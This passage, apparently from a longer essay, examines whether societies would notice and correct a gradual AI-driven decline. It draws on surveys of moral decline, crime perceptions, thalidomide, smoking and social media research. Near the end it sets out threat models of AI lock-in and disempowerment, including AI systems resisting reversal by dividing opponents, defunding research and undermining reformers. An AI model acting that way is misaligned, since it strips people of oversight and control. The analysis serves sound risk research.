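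People can also learn what the old level was from relatives and records. A mother can tell her daughter that she was hiking a few months after the same knee operation, and a hospital may have kept its records from 2015. Even people who have forgotten the old level can see that something is wrong by comparing their country with others. The rise in midlife deaths that Case and Deaton found among white Americans after 1999 was striking partly because deaths in the same age group had kept falling in countries such as France and Germany.

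These comparisons are useful only if they remain available and people trust them. In the measurement scenario, AI systems would eventually keep the hospital's records, and countries slow to adopt AI would be falling behind, so few people would treat them as a model. That leaves older people's memories, which others might dismiss because older people have a reputation for saying that everything used to be better.

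### Moral decline in every decade

That reputation seems to be deserved, though younger people are much the same. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions about whether people were becoming more or less honest, kind or moral. Pollsters had put these questions to a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. The share who said so stayed about the same throughout the 70 years. Surveys in 59 other countries gave a very similar result.

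The researchers then asked Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times. In one group of 698, the average rating was 4.91 for the year 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. Older people reported a larger total decline than younger people, but only because they were looking back over more years. Both groups reported the same decline per year.

Yet people's descriptions of the behaviour of their day hardly changed. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about current behaviour that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with about 4.5 million American respondents between 1965 and 2020. Pollsters asked, for example, whether people had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue, or had been treated with respect the day before. On average, the survey year explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. If kindness had been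 falling for decades, reports of kind acts should have become less common.

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two tendencies could together produce the illusion. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and the news reports plenty of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If this is right, people shouldn't see a decline in periods they can't remember, and they mostly don't. Respondents in another group thought the decline had started at about the time they were born, giving average ratings of 5.14 for people living 20 years before their birth, 5.13 for the year of their birth and 4.27 for 2021.

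If this explanation is right, the illusion should also weaken or vanish for people whom respondents know personally, since they mostly see such people behaving well. Respondents said that the friends, relatives and colleagues they had known since 2005 had become slightly *better*. This matters a great deal for the detection objection, because the false alarm was about strangers, while the objection relies on what people know about their own lives.

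Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* argues that the study doesn't establish that morality has held steady. Most of the questions about current behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015. One that goes back to the 1960s asks whether people are afraid to walk alone at night near home. The share who say yes has risen only from 34% to 37%, although the rate of violent crime is about 2.5 times as high as it was then. The answers may have changed so little because people moved to safer suburbs.

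The post also questions Mastroianni and Gilbert's statistics. In one long-running survey, the share of Americans who thought that most people could be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% in around 50 years. Their method counts this as a negligible change because the year explains only 0.8% of the variation. If the share falls steadily from 45% to 30%, the variance of the yearly averages, a measure of how spread out they are, is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The variance of individual yes-or-no answers is about 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234. The first is 0.8% of the second. People in any one year disagree so much that the method can count even a one-third fall in the share of trusting people as negligible.

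That criticism is right about the statistics, so the study's evidence of stability is weaker than it looks. The post's own explanation for the complaints is that people judge each year by the morals they learned as children. Someone born in 1940 might have learned to value churchgoing and chastity before marriage, and both did become less common, so she is correct by her own standards that morality has declined. Her grandchildren will one day be correct to say the same by their own standards, even if people remain just as kind and honest.

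If so, people's reference point for morals hardly moves after childhood, while their reference point for weather moves within about five years. No single value of *a* would describe both, and nobody knows whether health or safety is more like morals or weather. But both explanations have the same consequence for the detection objection: complaints of moral decline alone can't show anyone when something new has gone wrong, because Americans made them about as often in 1949 as in 2019.

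### Crime in the polls and in the records

People's impressions of crime are easier to check. The pollster Gallup asks Americans nearly every year whether there is more crime in the country than a year ago. *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (Asher, 2026) reports that 46% said yes in November 2026, the lowest share since 2001.

In fact crime has been falling fast. According to FBI figures in USAFacts' *Is crime in the US going up or down?* (2026), violent crime fell by 9.7% between 2024 and 2025, from 362.9 to 327.6 offences per 100,000 people, and property crime fell by 12.8%. The fall is unlikely to be the result of police departments discouraging reports, as New York's has done. Asher notes that murder also fell a lot in 2025, and so did crimes that victims had not reported to the police. He also found that five of the six cities that Americans considered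 least safe were heading for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years.

The public has made this mistake for a long time. Since 2001, the share of Americans who thought crime was rising has dropped below 50% only in 2025 and 2026. Yet the violent crime rate has fallen in all but six years since 1991, including most of the years when at least half of Americans thought crime was rising.

The answers partly reflect actual crime. The highest share Gallup has recorded was 89% in 1992, when crime was very high, and the recent fall in the share has come during a real fall in crime. But politics accounts for much of the recent change. In 2024, under a Democratic president, Gallup found that 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought crime was rising. By November 2026, under a Republican president, the shares were 35% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats. The Marshall Project (2025), a news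 organisation that covers criminal justice, describes the same reversal under earlier presidents. The party out of power is usually more worried, and Asher counts only 5 exceptions in the last 32 years of Gallup's survey.

Republicans and Democrats were looking at the same national trend. If AI systems ran the police, whether people thought crime had got worse might depend mainly on which party had introduced the systems.

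People are usually less gloomy about their own neighbourhoods than about the country. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) reports that in October 2025, 49% thought crime was rising nationally and 30% thought it was rising locally. Only 12% considered local crime very or extremely serious, compared with 49% for the country. As with moral decline, the error is larger when people judge a place or group they know mostly from the news. But people also misjudge their own areas. In 2022, 56% said crime had risen in theirs, the highest share since Gallup began asking in 1972.

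### How much a complaint is worth

False alarms make true alarms less useful, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose most people say that life is getting worse in 90% of the years when it is, and in 75% of the years when it isn't. Suppose also that, before hearing from them, an official thinks that a bad year and a good year are equally likely. If people then say that life is getting worse, the chance that they are right is

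0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 55%

The official has learned almost nothing, even though people missed only one bad year in ten. The actual false alarm rate for crime since 2001 has, if anything, been higher than 75%.

Shifting reference points make this worse. If a decline is so slow that people complain in only 75% of bad years, the same share as in good years, a complaint carries no information, and the chance that the year is bad stays at 50%. Getting used to slow losses therefore doesn't cancel out the error of complaining in good years. People who do both will complain about equally often whether the year is good or bad.

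The detection objection faces a serious difficulty in the unease version of the scenario, where many people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong. Officials could dismiss the unease in good faith, since people have felt this way in every decade since pollsters began asking, and in the past officials would usually have been right to dismiss it.

More complaints would help the official if they were independent. In the example, a complaint is only 1.2 times as likely in a bad year as in a good one. If ten groups complained, each judging from its own experience, the odds of a bad year would rise from even to 1.2¹⁰, or about six to one, and the official's estimate would rise from 50% to 86%. The other nine complaints would add little to the first if all the groups had watched the same news or consulted the same AI assistant.

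A better solution is to ask people about their own recent experiences instead of trends. The US government's victim survey asks people which crimes they have experienced in the past six months, and statisticians compare the answers from year to year. Respondents don't have to remember what life was like ten years ago or guess what is happening in other cities. As long as they report recent events accurately, a moving reference point or a rosy memory of the past can't distort the comparison much.

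The wording of the questions still matters, because people can change what they mean by a word. Mastroianni and Gilbert give the example of Los Angeles residents, who might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022. The meanings of "satisfied", "safe" and "healthy" could change in the same way. A hospital that wanted to know whether it was sending people home too early should therefore ask patients, a year after their operation, whether they can climb a flight of stairs rather than whether they are happy with their recovery. If the share who could climb the stairs fell from 90% to 70%, the decline would show even if every patient had come to think that limping was normal. But the hospital would have to start asking before the decline began, because later patients couldn't say how earlier ones had recovered.

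## Knowing that something is wrong without knowing the cause

Asking patients whether they can climb stairs can show a hospital that recovery has got worse, but not why. If the region blames the wrong cause, it will spend money without helping patients walk better.

Christiano expects society to make this kind of mistake. In *What failure looks like*, public unease produces movements for reform, but they "won't be well-directed". He doesn't say what they would aim at. They might blame the wrong people, such as immigrants or whichever party is in office, or demand more of what caused the trouble. Voters who felt unsafe under an automated police force could elect a government that promised to halve the crime figures, which would increase the pressure on the software to reduce reports. In the essay, AI-designed legislation also stays popular partly through "increasingly convincing narratives"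 about where the world is going, so people may get their wrong explanations from the systems at fault.

### Causes that change together

Suppose that within a few years, 200 of a country's 400 hospitals buy discharge software, and 200 cut their physiotherapy staff. If the two decisions were unrelated, about 100 hospitals would have done both, 100 neither, 100 only the first and 100 only the second. Researchers could easily compare these groups. But hospitals that are short of money tend to do both. Say 195 did both, 195 did neither, 5 only bought the software and 5 only cut staff. The correlation between the changes is 0.95, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always go together.

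Even if patients at the first 195 hospitals clearly do worse than patients at the other 195, comparing the two groups can't show which change hurt them. Nearly all the information about which change did comes from the remaining ten hospitals, and a few of those may be unusual for other reasons.

When two suspected causes have a correlation of *r*, the variance of each one's estimated effect (the square of its typical error) grows by a factor of

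1 ÷ (1 − r²)

When *r* is 0.95, 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²) is about 10, so researchers would need about ten times as many hospitals to estimate each effect as precisely as they could if the causes were uncorrelated.

| Correlation between the two causes | Data needed, compared with unrelated causes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times |
| 0.95 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 50 times |
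| 1 | No amount is enough |

The combined effect of the two changes is easier to estimate in this example because so many hospitals made both or neither. The variance of the estimate is about half what it would be if the changes were unrelated. People can therefore be quite sure that a package of changes did harm while having little idea which part of it was responsible.

National trends help even less. Any two things that rise steadily over the same fifteen years have a correlation close to 1. In the measurement scenario, AI systems spread through hospitals, police forces, newsrooms and offices at about the same time, so anyone who suspected one of them would have trouble separating its effects from those of the others.

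### Thalidomide and cigarettes

Researchers have sometimes found the cause of a new harm quickly. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Taken during a few weeks of early pregnancy, it could stop a baby's arms and legs from developing. It injured roughly 10,000 babies, many of whom died.

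At first, some people suspected fallout from nuclear tests. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, asked the mothers of affected babies what they had taken, and in November 1961 he told Grünenthal that he suspected its drug. The company withdrew it later that month, after a newspaper reported his suspicion. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently suspected the drug. West German doctors stopped seeing new cases about eight months after the withdrawal, which made it almost certain that the drug was the cause. In Japan, where the recall came only in September 1962, the injuries continued longer.

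Doctors had rarely seen these malformations, so a handful of cases in one city alarmed them. The harm also appeared within nine months, and many mothers hadn't taken the drug.

Cigarettes had none of these features. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained part of the rise. Smoking had become common, but so had cars and tarred roads, and the epidemiologist Richard Doll at first suspected the cars and roads. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients with 709 similar patients who mostly had other diseases. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 (about 4%) of the 649 men without it. With so few non-smokers even in the second group, there were few people to compare smokers with.

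Doll and Hill went on to follow about 40,000 British doctors, and found that those who smoked more were more likely to die of lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a gene might make people both want to smoke and get cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*. Suppose a hidden trait multiplies the risk of cancer by *k*, and smoking itself does nothing. If a share *p* of smokers and a share *q* of non-smokers have the trait, then smokers will get cancer more often than non-smokers by a factor of

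(1 + p(k − 1)) ÷ (1 + q(k − 1))

This can't be more than *p* ÷ *q*, however large *k* is. A trait found in 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers could make smokers look at most three times as likely to get cancer. But smokers were about nine times as likely, so a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among them, and nobody could name a plausible one.

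Cornfield's argument supports the detection objection when a harm is severe. But if an AI system raised some risk by 20%, a hidden trait only 1.2 times as common among its users as among other people could explain the whole difference, and there are always many such traits.

Official bodies accepted smoking as the cause in 1962 in Britain and 1964 in the United States, about 40 years after lung cancer deaths began to rise. Tobacco companies had spent much of the preceding decade arguing that the question was still open. An executive at one of them wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". An AI system with a reason to protect itself could produce doubt for far less money.

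### Teenagers, phones and social media

In several Western countries, teenagers' mental health has worsened since around the time they got smartphones. More than 120 researchers assessed 26 common claims about this for *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*, and a large majority agreed that the decline was real. *A Consensus Statement on Potential Negative Impacts* (Capraro, Globig and colleagues, 2025), a version of the same project, called the evidence for age limits and school phone bans preliminary. So most of these experts accept that something has gone wrong but disagree about the cause and the remedy.

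Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough*, separate the question of whether social media is reasonably safe for teenagers from the question of whether it was a substantial cause of the national declines that began in the early 2010s. They think it is unsafe and was a substantial cause, and they draw on surveys, company documents, experiments in which people cut down on social media, and several other kinds of evidence.

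The second claim is much harder to establish than the first. Suppose 10% of light users and 13% of heavy users are depressed, and heavy users grow from none to 30% of all teenagers. If heavy use causes the whole difference, it raises the national rate from 10% to 10.9%. If the national rate went from 10% to 15%, heavy use would account for less than a fifth of the rise, even though it was harming many thousands of people. But social media might also hurt teenagers who don't use it, for example because their friends now make all their plans there. A comparison of users with non-users would miss that harm, because both groups suffer it.

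Most studies compare heavier users of social media with lighter ones. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, by Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, found that Australian teenagers who spent more than two hours a day on social media had a slightly higher risk of severe depressive symptoms a year later. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that even reviews of many earlier reviews have found only small associations. Hidden differences between people could easily produce associations this small, in either direction. The Wellbeing Research Centre (2026) in Oxford reports that young people who use social media for less than an hour a day have higher wellbeing than those who don't use it at all. That might mean a little social media is good for them, or that teenagers with no accounts tend to have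 strict parents or few friends.

Natural experiments get around some of this, because they compare similar people who got access at different times for reasons unrelated to their mental health. *The declining mental health of the young* cites studies of Facebook's spread across American colleges and broadband's spread through several European countries, which found that access harmed young people's wellbeing. The paper concludes that this "seems to settle the matter". The studies are good evidence that such technologies can do harm. But broadband also brings games, films and shopping, and Facebook on a student's laptop in 2005 was very different from a video feed on a 13-year-old's phone.

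Part of the case against a general effect rests on differences between countries. *happiness and social media* (2026), a summary of the World Happiness Report, points out that in much of the world young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. According to Mansfield and colleagues (2025), the US National Academies concluded that published research did not support the claim that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. Haidt and Rausch, by contrast, treat the pattern across countries as evidence for their side.

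Experts who disagree are often reading different studies. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped. Parents and teenagers also disagree. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of parents who worry about teenagers' mental health name social media as the main influence on it, compared with 22% of teenagers. Teenagers know how they feel and how they spend their evenings, but they can't know how they would feel if they had grown up without phones.

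### Australia's age limit

Australia acted without waiting for agreement. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. About two-thirds of parents support the law. Britain, France, Spain and other countries have moved towards similar laws.

Australia's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the change and again about three months after it. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives these results:

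| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing stayed about the same. This is weak evidence on whether social media makes children unhappy, because so few of them stopped using it. If quitting completely raised a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, an average child would move from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. But the share of children using the platforms fell by only 4.4 percentage points, so average wellbeing would rise by 0.2 × 0.044, or about 0.009 standard deviations. A survey of 803 children can reliably detect only changes of roughly 0.1 standard deviations or more, so even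 a benefit ten times as large would be hard to see.

eSafety concludes that nobody can yet judge whether the law works, and mostly blames the platforms. Among children who still had accounts, half said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. A separate study of 408 teenagers found much the same. According to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026), more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds that between 15% and 19% had used a fake account.

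The law also took effect nationwide on the same day, so researchers can't compare one state with another. Part of any change could be seasonal. eSafety found that children were doing more homework in the second survey, but the first survey had run into the summer holidays. Researchers can compare children under the age limit with teenagers just over it. In the Newcastle study, daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, so the law may have reduced use more than a before-and-after comparison shows.

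Australia's case supports the detection objection in one way, because a democracy passed a strong law against rich companies while experts were still arguing about the cause. It is still unclear whether the law targets the right cause. If teenagers' mental health doesn't improve, supporters can say that platforms ignored the rules, and opponents can say that social media was never the problem. The evidence so far would fit either explanation.

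### Young people and entry-level jobs

Economists now have a similar problem with AI itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates and the post-pandemic hiring boom was ending. Companies therefore had, at about the same time, several reasons to hire fewer beginners.

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear drop in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians had also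 lost ground in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These findings are compatible. A weak economy could have reduced hiring everywhere while AI reduced it further in some occupations. But a young person who can't find work can't tell which is responsible, and economists with millions of payroll records haven't agreed on how much AI has contributed.

| Harm | When it began to show | When experts agreed on the cause | What settled it |
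|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Late 1950s | 1961–62 | Mothers' accounts, and the end of new cases after withdrawal |
| Lung cancer from smoking | 1920s | Early 1960s | Long follow-up and a very large difference in risk |
| Teenagers' worse mental health | Early 2010s | Not yet | – |
| Fewer jobs for young people | Around 2022 | Not yet | – |

The widespread use of AI would probably resemble the last two cases more than thalidomide, because it changes many things at once and few of its likely harms are as distinctive as a missing arm.

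### Whom voters blame

Voters may not need to diagnose a problem themselves. If they vote out governments whenever life gets worse, politicians who want to keep their jobs have a reason to find the cause. Political scientists call this retrospective voting. It can correct a decline only if voters punish governments for things that governments can influence.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters often know something is wrong without knowing who is responsible. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916 and scared tourists away from the beaches. President Woodrow Wilson could hardly have prevented the attacks, but Achen and Bartels estimated that they reduced his vote share in the beach counties by about 3 percentage points that November.

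Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall tested this in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They examined fatal shark attacks across the United States from 1872 to 2012 and found no sign that the attacks generally hurt the president's party. The New Jersey result also depended on choices such as which counties to count as beach counties, and equally large swings were common in places and years without attacks. Achen and Bartels have defended their finding, but one election in one state is weak evidence that voters generally punish presidents for shark attacks.

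There is better evidence that voters punish governments less when they can't tell who is responsible. In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993), G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten studied 102 elections in 19 democracies. A single party that was clearly in control lost votes when the economy did badly. The connection was much weaker where power was divided, such as when several parties governed together or the opposition controlled the upper house.

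AI could divide responsibility even further. A city council might buy police software from a private company to meet a national target, and rely on another company's software to audit the results. If crime rose, each could plausibly blame the others. In Argentina, people at least knew that the government had interfered with the inflation figures, and the next government could stop the interference. If every party governed with similar AI systems, voters could keep replacing the government without removing the cause.

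### Trials and staggered roll-outs

Researchers can sometimes separate causes that normally go together by introducing one of them on its own. If a country chose hospitals at random to get discharge software, the software would have almost no correlation with staff cuts or anything else that might affect patients.

A staggered roll-out is the next best option. Suppose the share of patients still limping after a year rises from 10% to 25% at hospitals with the software, and from 10% to 14% at hospitals that don't have it yet. The software probably explains 11 points of the 15-percentage-point rise, and something else explains the other 4. This assumes that, without the software, limping would have risen equally in both groups of hospitals.

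*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study lockable pouches that keep students off their phones all day. American schools adopted the pouches at different times, and the study matched the manufacturer's sales records with surveys, test scores and phone location signals. Phone use fell substantially, but test scores hardly changed on average. In the first year, students' wellbeing fell and disciplinary incidents rose. The disciplinary problems later faded, and wellbeing rose above its original level. According to City Journal's *Do School Phone Bans Work?*, it was 0.16 standard deviations above that level in the second year.

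An official who checked the results after one year would have concluded that the pouches made students unhappy, and might have stopped using them. The study doesn't show why wellbeing improved. Matthew Gentzkow, who co-wrote it, suggests in Stanford's *National study of school cellphone bans shows benefits are not immediate* that students may have started playing and talking together at lunch. If so, a trial that took phones from only a few students in each school would have missed most of the benefit, because their friends would still have been looking at screens.

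Ngo's argument that an automated economy would be easier to measure than today's is particularly strong when it comes to finding causes. Software leaves logs of what it decided and when, and a city can run different versions in different districts far more easily than it can retrain half its police officers. AI could also search old records for accidental experiments, such as a hospital that got its software two years late because of a contract dispute. Researchers might then need only months to establish whether a system causes harm, which took decades for cigarettes.

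But better analysis can't make up for the lack of a comparison group. If every hospital gets the same software in the same week, even perfect logs of its decisions won't show how patients would have done without it. Trials can also miss harm that comes from many systems acting together. Suppose every company finds that AI does the work of its junior staff better, and stops hiring them. Each company's trial would be a success, and none would show that the whole industry will be short of experienced people in fifteen years. The logs also wouldn't be an independent check, because the companies and agencies being judged would control them.

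### Putting things back without a full diagnosis

People don't always have to understand a problem to fix it. When Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in 1961, it only needed to know which product to stop selling. Researchers didn't identify the main protein the drug attaches to until 2010.

A false theory sometimes leads to the right remedy. In the summer of 1858, the Thames smelled so strongly of sewage that Parliament paid for new sewers. Most officials wrongly believed that cholera spread through foul air rather than contaminated water, but the sewers carried away the waste that polluted both. When cholera returned in 1866, it mainly struck a part of east London that the new system didn't yet serve. But the same theory had done harm ten years before Parliament acted, when officials trying to get rid of the smell flushed cesspits and sewers into the river that supplied much of the city's drinking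 water.

A more reliable method is to reverse several changes at once and see whether things improve. Suppose ten changes happened before a decline and one of them caused it. Reversing them one at a time could take nine rounds to find the cause. Reversing half of the possible causes each time, and narrowing the search to the half that contains the real one, takes at most four. That would take up to four years for a harm that clears up within a year, but most of a century for something like lung cancer, which develops over decades. The results are also hard to interpret if several changes each did part of the damage, or if other conditions keep changing during the search.

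People in a hurry could reverse every change that might have caused the harm, but the more changes they had to reverse, the more good ones they would lose. The hospitals in the earlier example could get rid of the software and rehire their physiotherapists. With only two changes to reverse, that would be feasible if the staff could still manage discharges themselves. But if a country had brought in fifty AI systems and two were harmful, it would have to give up forty-eight good ones. In Christiano's story, countries that slow down also fall behind those that don't.

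## Whether the warning comes in time to act

A country that has found out which AI systems are harming it may still be too late to get rid of them. Lock-in is a state of affairs that people can no longer reverse, even if they want to. The detection objection works only if people finish all five steps before lock-in:

date the decline begins + time to notice + time to find the cause + time to act < date of lock-in

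Here, the time to notice is how long people take to feel the decline, compare it with the past and combine their experiences. Past delays have ranged from about four years for thalidomide to about half a century for leaded petrol. Both products ruined many lives, but companies and governments could still take them off the market. In the measurement scenario, AI systems gradually take over the police, the statistics and the news, so at some point people lose the power to remove those systems.

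### Too slow to notice, too fast to stop

Clarke thinks fast change would make people more likely to notice a problem but less likely to be able to fix it. If change is too fast, the first clear warning may come too late to act on. If it is too slow, the warnings may never be clear, or people may ignore them.

The earlier model of moving reference points can illustrate this with the same numbers. Suppose that finding the cause and acting on it takes another ten years. Suppose also that lock-in comes once conditions have fallen by 40 points, because the spread of AI that makes life worse also makes the decline harder to reverse.

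| Fall per year | People notice in | Correction in | Lock-in in | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Never | – | Year 40 | No |
| 1.6 points | Year 8 | Year 18 | Year 25 | Yes |
| 2 points | Year 4 | Year 14 | Year 20 | Yes |
| 3 points | Year 2 | Year 12 | Year 13 | Barely |
| 4 points | Year 2 | Year 12 | Year 10 | No |

With these invented numbers, people can stop the decline only if it is between about 1.5 and 3.3 points a year. Good records would help with slower declines, and preparation would help with faster ones. If finding the cause and acting took five years instead of ten, people could also stop a decline of 4 points a year.

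Clarke similarly suggests having institutions ready to respond to warnings, and a reputable literature that describes in advance what the early warnings would look like. He is very unsure whether faster progress would be better or worse, but leans towards worse, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed.

### Getting richer while losing influence

All this assumes that life gets worse before lock-in, and it might not. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose out to AI. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence, while in absolute disempowerment they can no longer secure basic needs. If relative disempowerment comes first and people can't reverse it, living standards will start to fall only after lock-in, and watching them won't warn people in time to act.

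Suppose an economy grows by 15% a year while the share of its income that people control shrinks by 8% a year. People's income then grows by 5.8% a year, because 1.15 × 0.92 is 1.058. After 20 years their income has tripled, but their share of the economy's income has fallen from 100% to 19%.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pattern in government and culture. An automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, while elections influence it less and less. Their cultural example is Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of them make more elaborate art and stay in closer touch with one another, but their cultures are marginal within the countries that now surround them.

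Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing might then become unaffordable even though the economy was producing more than ever. People would certainly notice that, but in the example above, they would have a fifth of the economy's income to fix it with, against systems that controlled the rest.

People's pay might provide an earlier warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People would notice the collapse, and they could still strike because some work would still depend on them. The objector can take some hope from this model, but people would not have much time to act, and those living on investments or state payments might not mind the collapse.

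Tom Davidson doubts that people's share would shrink. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. He expects this to concentrate wealth, but not to disempower everybody.

Jan Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that owning something in name can mean very little. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago, the king had a real say over customs revenue and could spend it, but he now has neither power.

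Another commenter thought the example supported the opposite conclusion, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II tried again and lost his throne. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. This counts against a loss of power so smooth that nobody sees it. It is less encouraging about the fifth step, since Charles and James saw what was happening, resisted, and lost.

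### Measuring influence itself

If living standards give no warning, people could try to track their own influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the AI share of national output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking how much of the most popular culture people still produce and how complicated laws have become.

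Some of these figures would be hard to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that heavy use of AI can be a good sign or a bad one. Programmers who let AI write all their code might be getting far more of what they want, or might no longer understand their own software. The post suggests interviewing the people involved, and testing human supervisors by slipping in AI decisions that they ought to reject. A hospital could test its doctors by adding discharge recommendations for a few patients who plainly aren't ready to go home, and counting how many the doctors approve.

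A test like that could reveal a loss of control years before patients were harmed. A commenter on the post warned that it would miss some failures, because supervisors who spot a mistake may let it through if their employer doesn't want the liability of knowing about it. People are also less likely to want to run the test when everyone is getting richer.

### Pressures that reinforce one another

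Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice in time and coordinate a response, mainly because they think the links between parts of society could make matters worse. People usually expect these links to correct problems, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments.

Companies can use their influence to harm people as well as to help them. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that replace workers with AI would have similar reasons to do this and more money to do it with.

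A remedy in one area can also weaken another. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But a government that relies on its citizens' taxes has to care whether they are productive and cooperative. It would have less reason to care if its money came from AI companies, and its citizens would depend on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which tend to be less accountable to the public. Letting the state protect people from harmful AI culture carries a similar risk, because it gives the state more control over what they see and hear.

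Rulers have also always needed people to enforce their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can stall. If AI systems did this work, and could predict a protest and break it up early, people would lose the last resort that has backed up their other ways of objecting.

The argument is theoretical, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how quickly any of this would happen. Their tobacco example also turned out better than they mention. Governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising while the companies were still rich, so wealth doesn't always bring enough influence to prevent regulation. But those governments still answered to millions of voters whose work and taxes they needed.

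### Clarke's five routes to lock-in

Clarke asks more concretely what would stop people from changing course, and describes five routes to lock-in.

The first is a collective action problem, in which each organisation does better by using AI even if all of them would be better off holding back. A police chief may know that the department's crime-prediction software is biased, but a chief who drops it will probably see reported crime rise and miss out on a promotion.

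Regulatory capture happens when the people who profit from a system gain influence over its regulators. Clarke's example is Facebook, which knew about the problems with user data and misinformation around the 2016 US election. It spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019, while lawmakers were considering new rules.

Both problems are harder to solve when it's unclear whether anything is wrong, because people won't make sacrifices together for a problem that half of them don't see. AI-made misinformation could make this worse just by scattering the attention of the people trying to understand the problem, even if no one believed it.

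Dependency means society can no longer manage without the systems. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would make the distant future worse. He expects people would try to modify the grid and discredit the research, but wouldn't give up electricity. Dependency on AI could go deeper. A country whose doctors and lawyers were mostly AI systems would probably close most of its medical and law schools to save money, and within a generation few people would know how to do the work.

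In the last route, the AI systems oppose attempts to take back control. How far they go depends on how broadly they can plan. Police software that only tries to minimise each day's complaints might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents by drawing their attention to different issues, cut funding for research into better goals, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement.

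Clarke finds each of these routes in at least one historical case:

| Route | Climate change | Spread of farming | Colonisation of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulatory capture | Yes | – | – |
| Real ambiguity | Yes | – | Yes |
| Dependency | – | Yes | – |
| Opposition to reversal | – | – | Yes |

Farming arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years, because it brought harder labour, a poorer diet and more epidemics. But farmers could feed more children, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers and drove them out. After some generations, farming communities had too many people to return to hunting and gathering, and had lost many of the skills it required.

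### The Māori and British settlers

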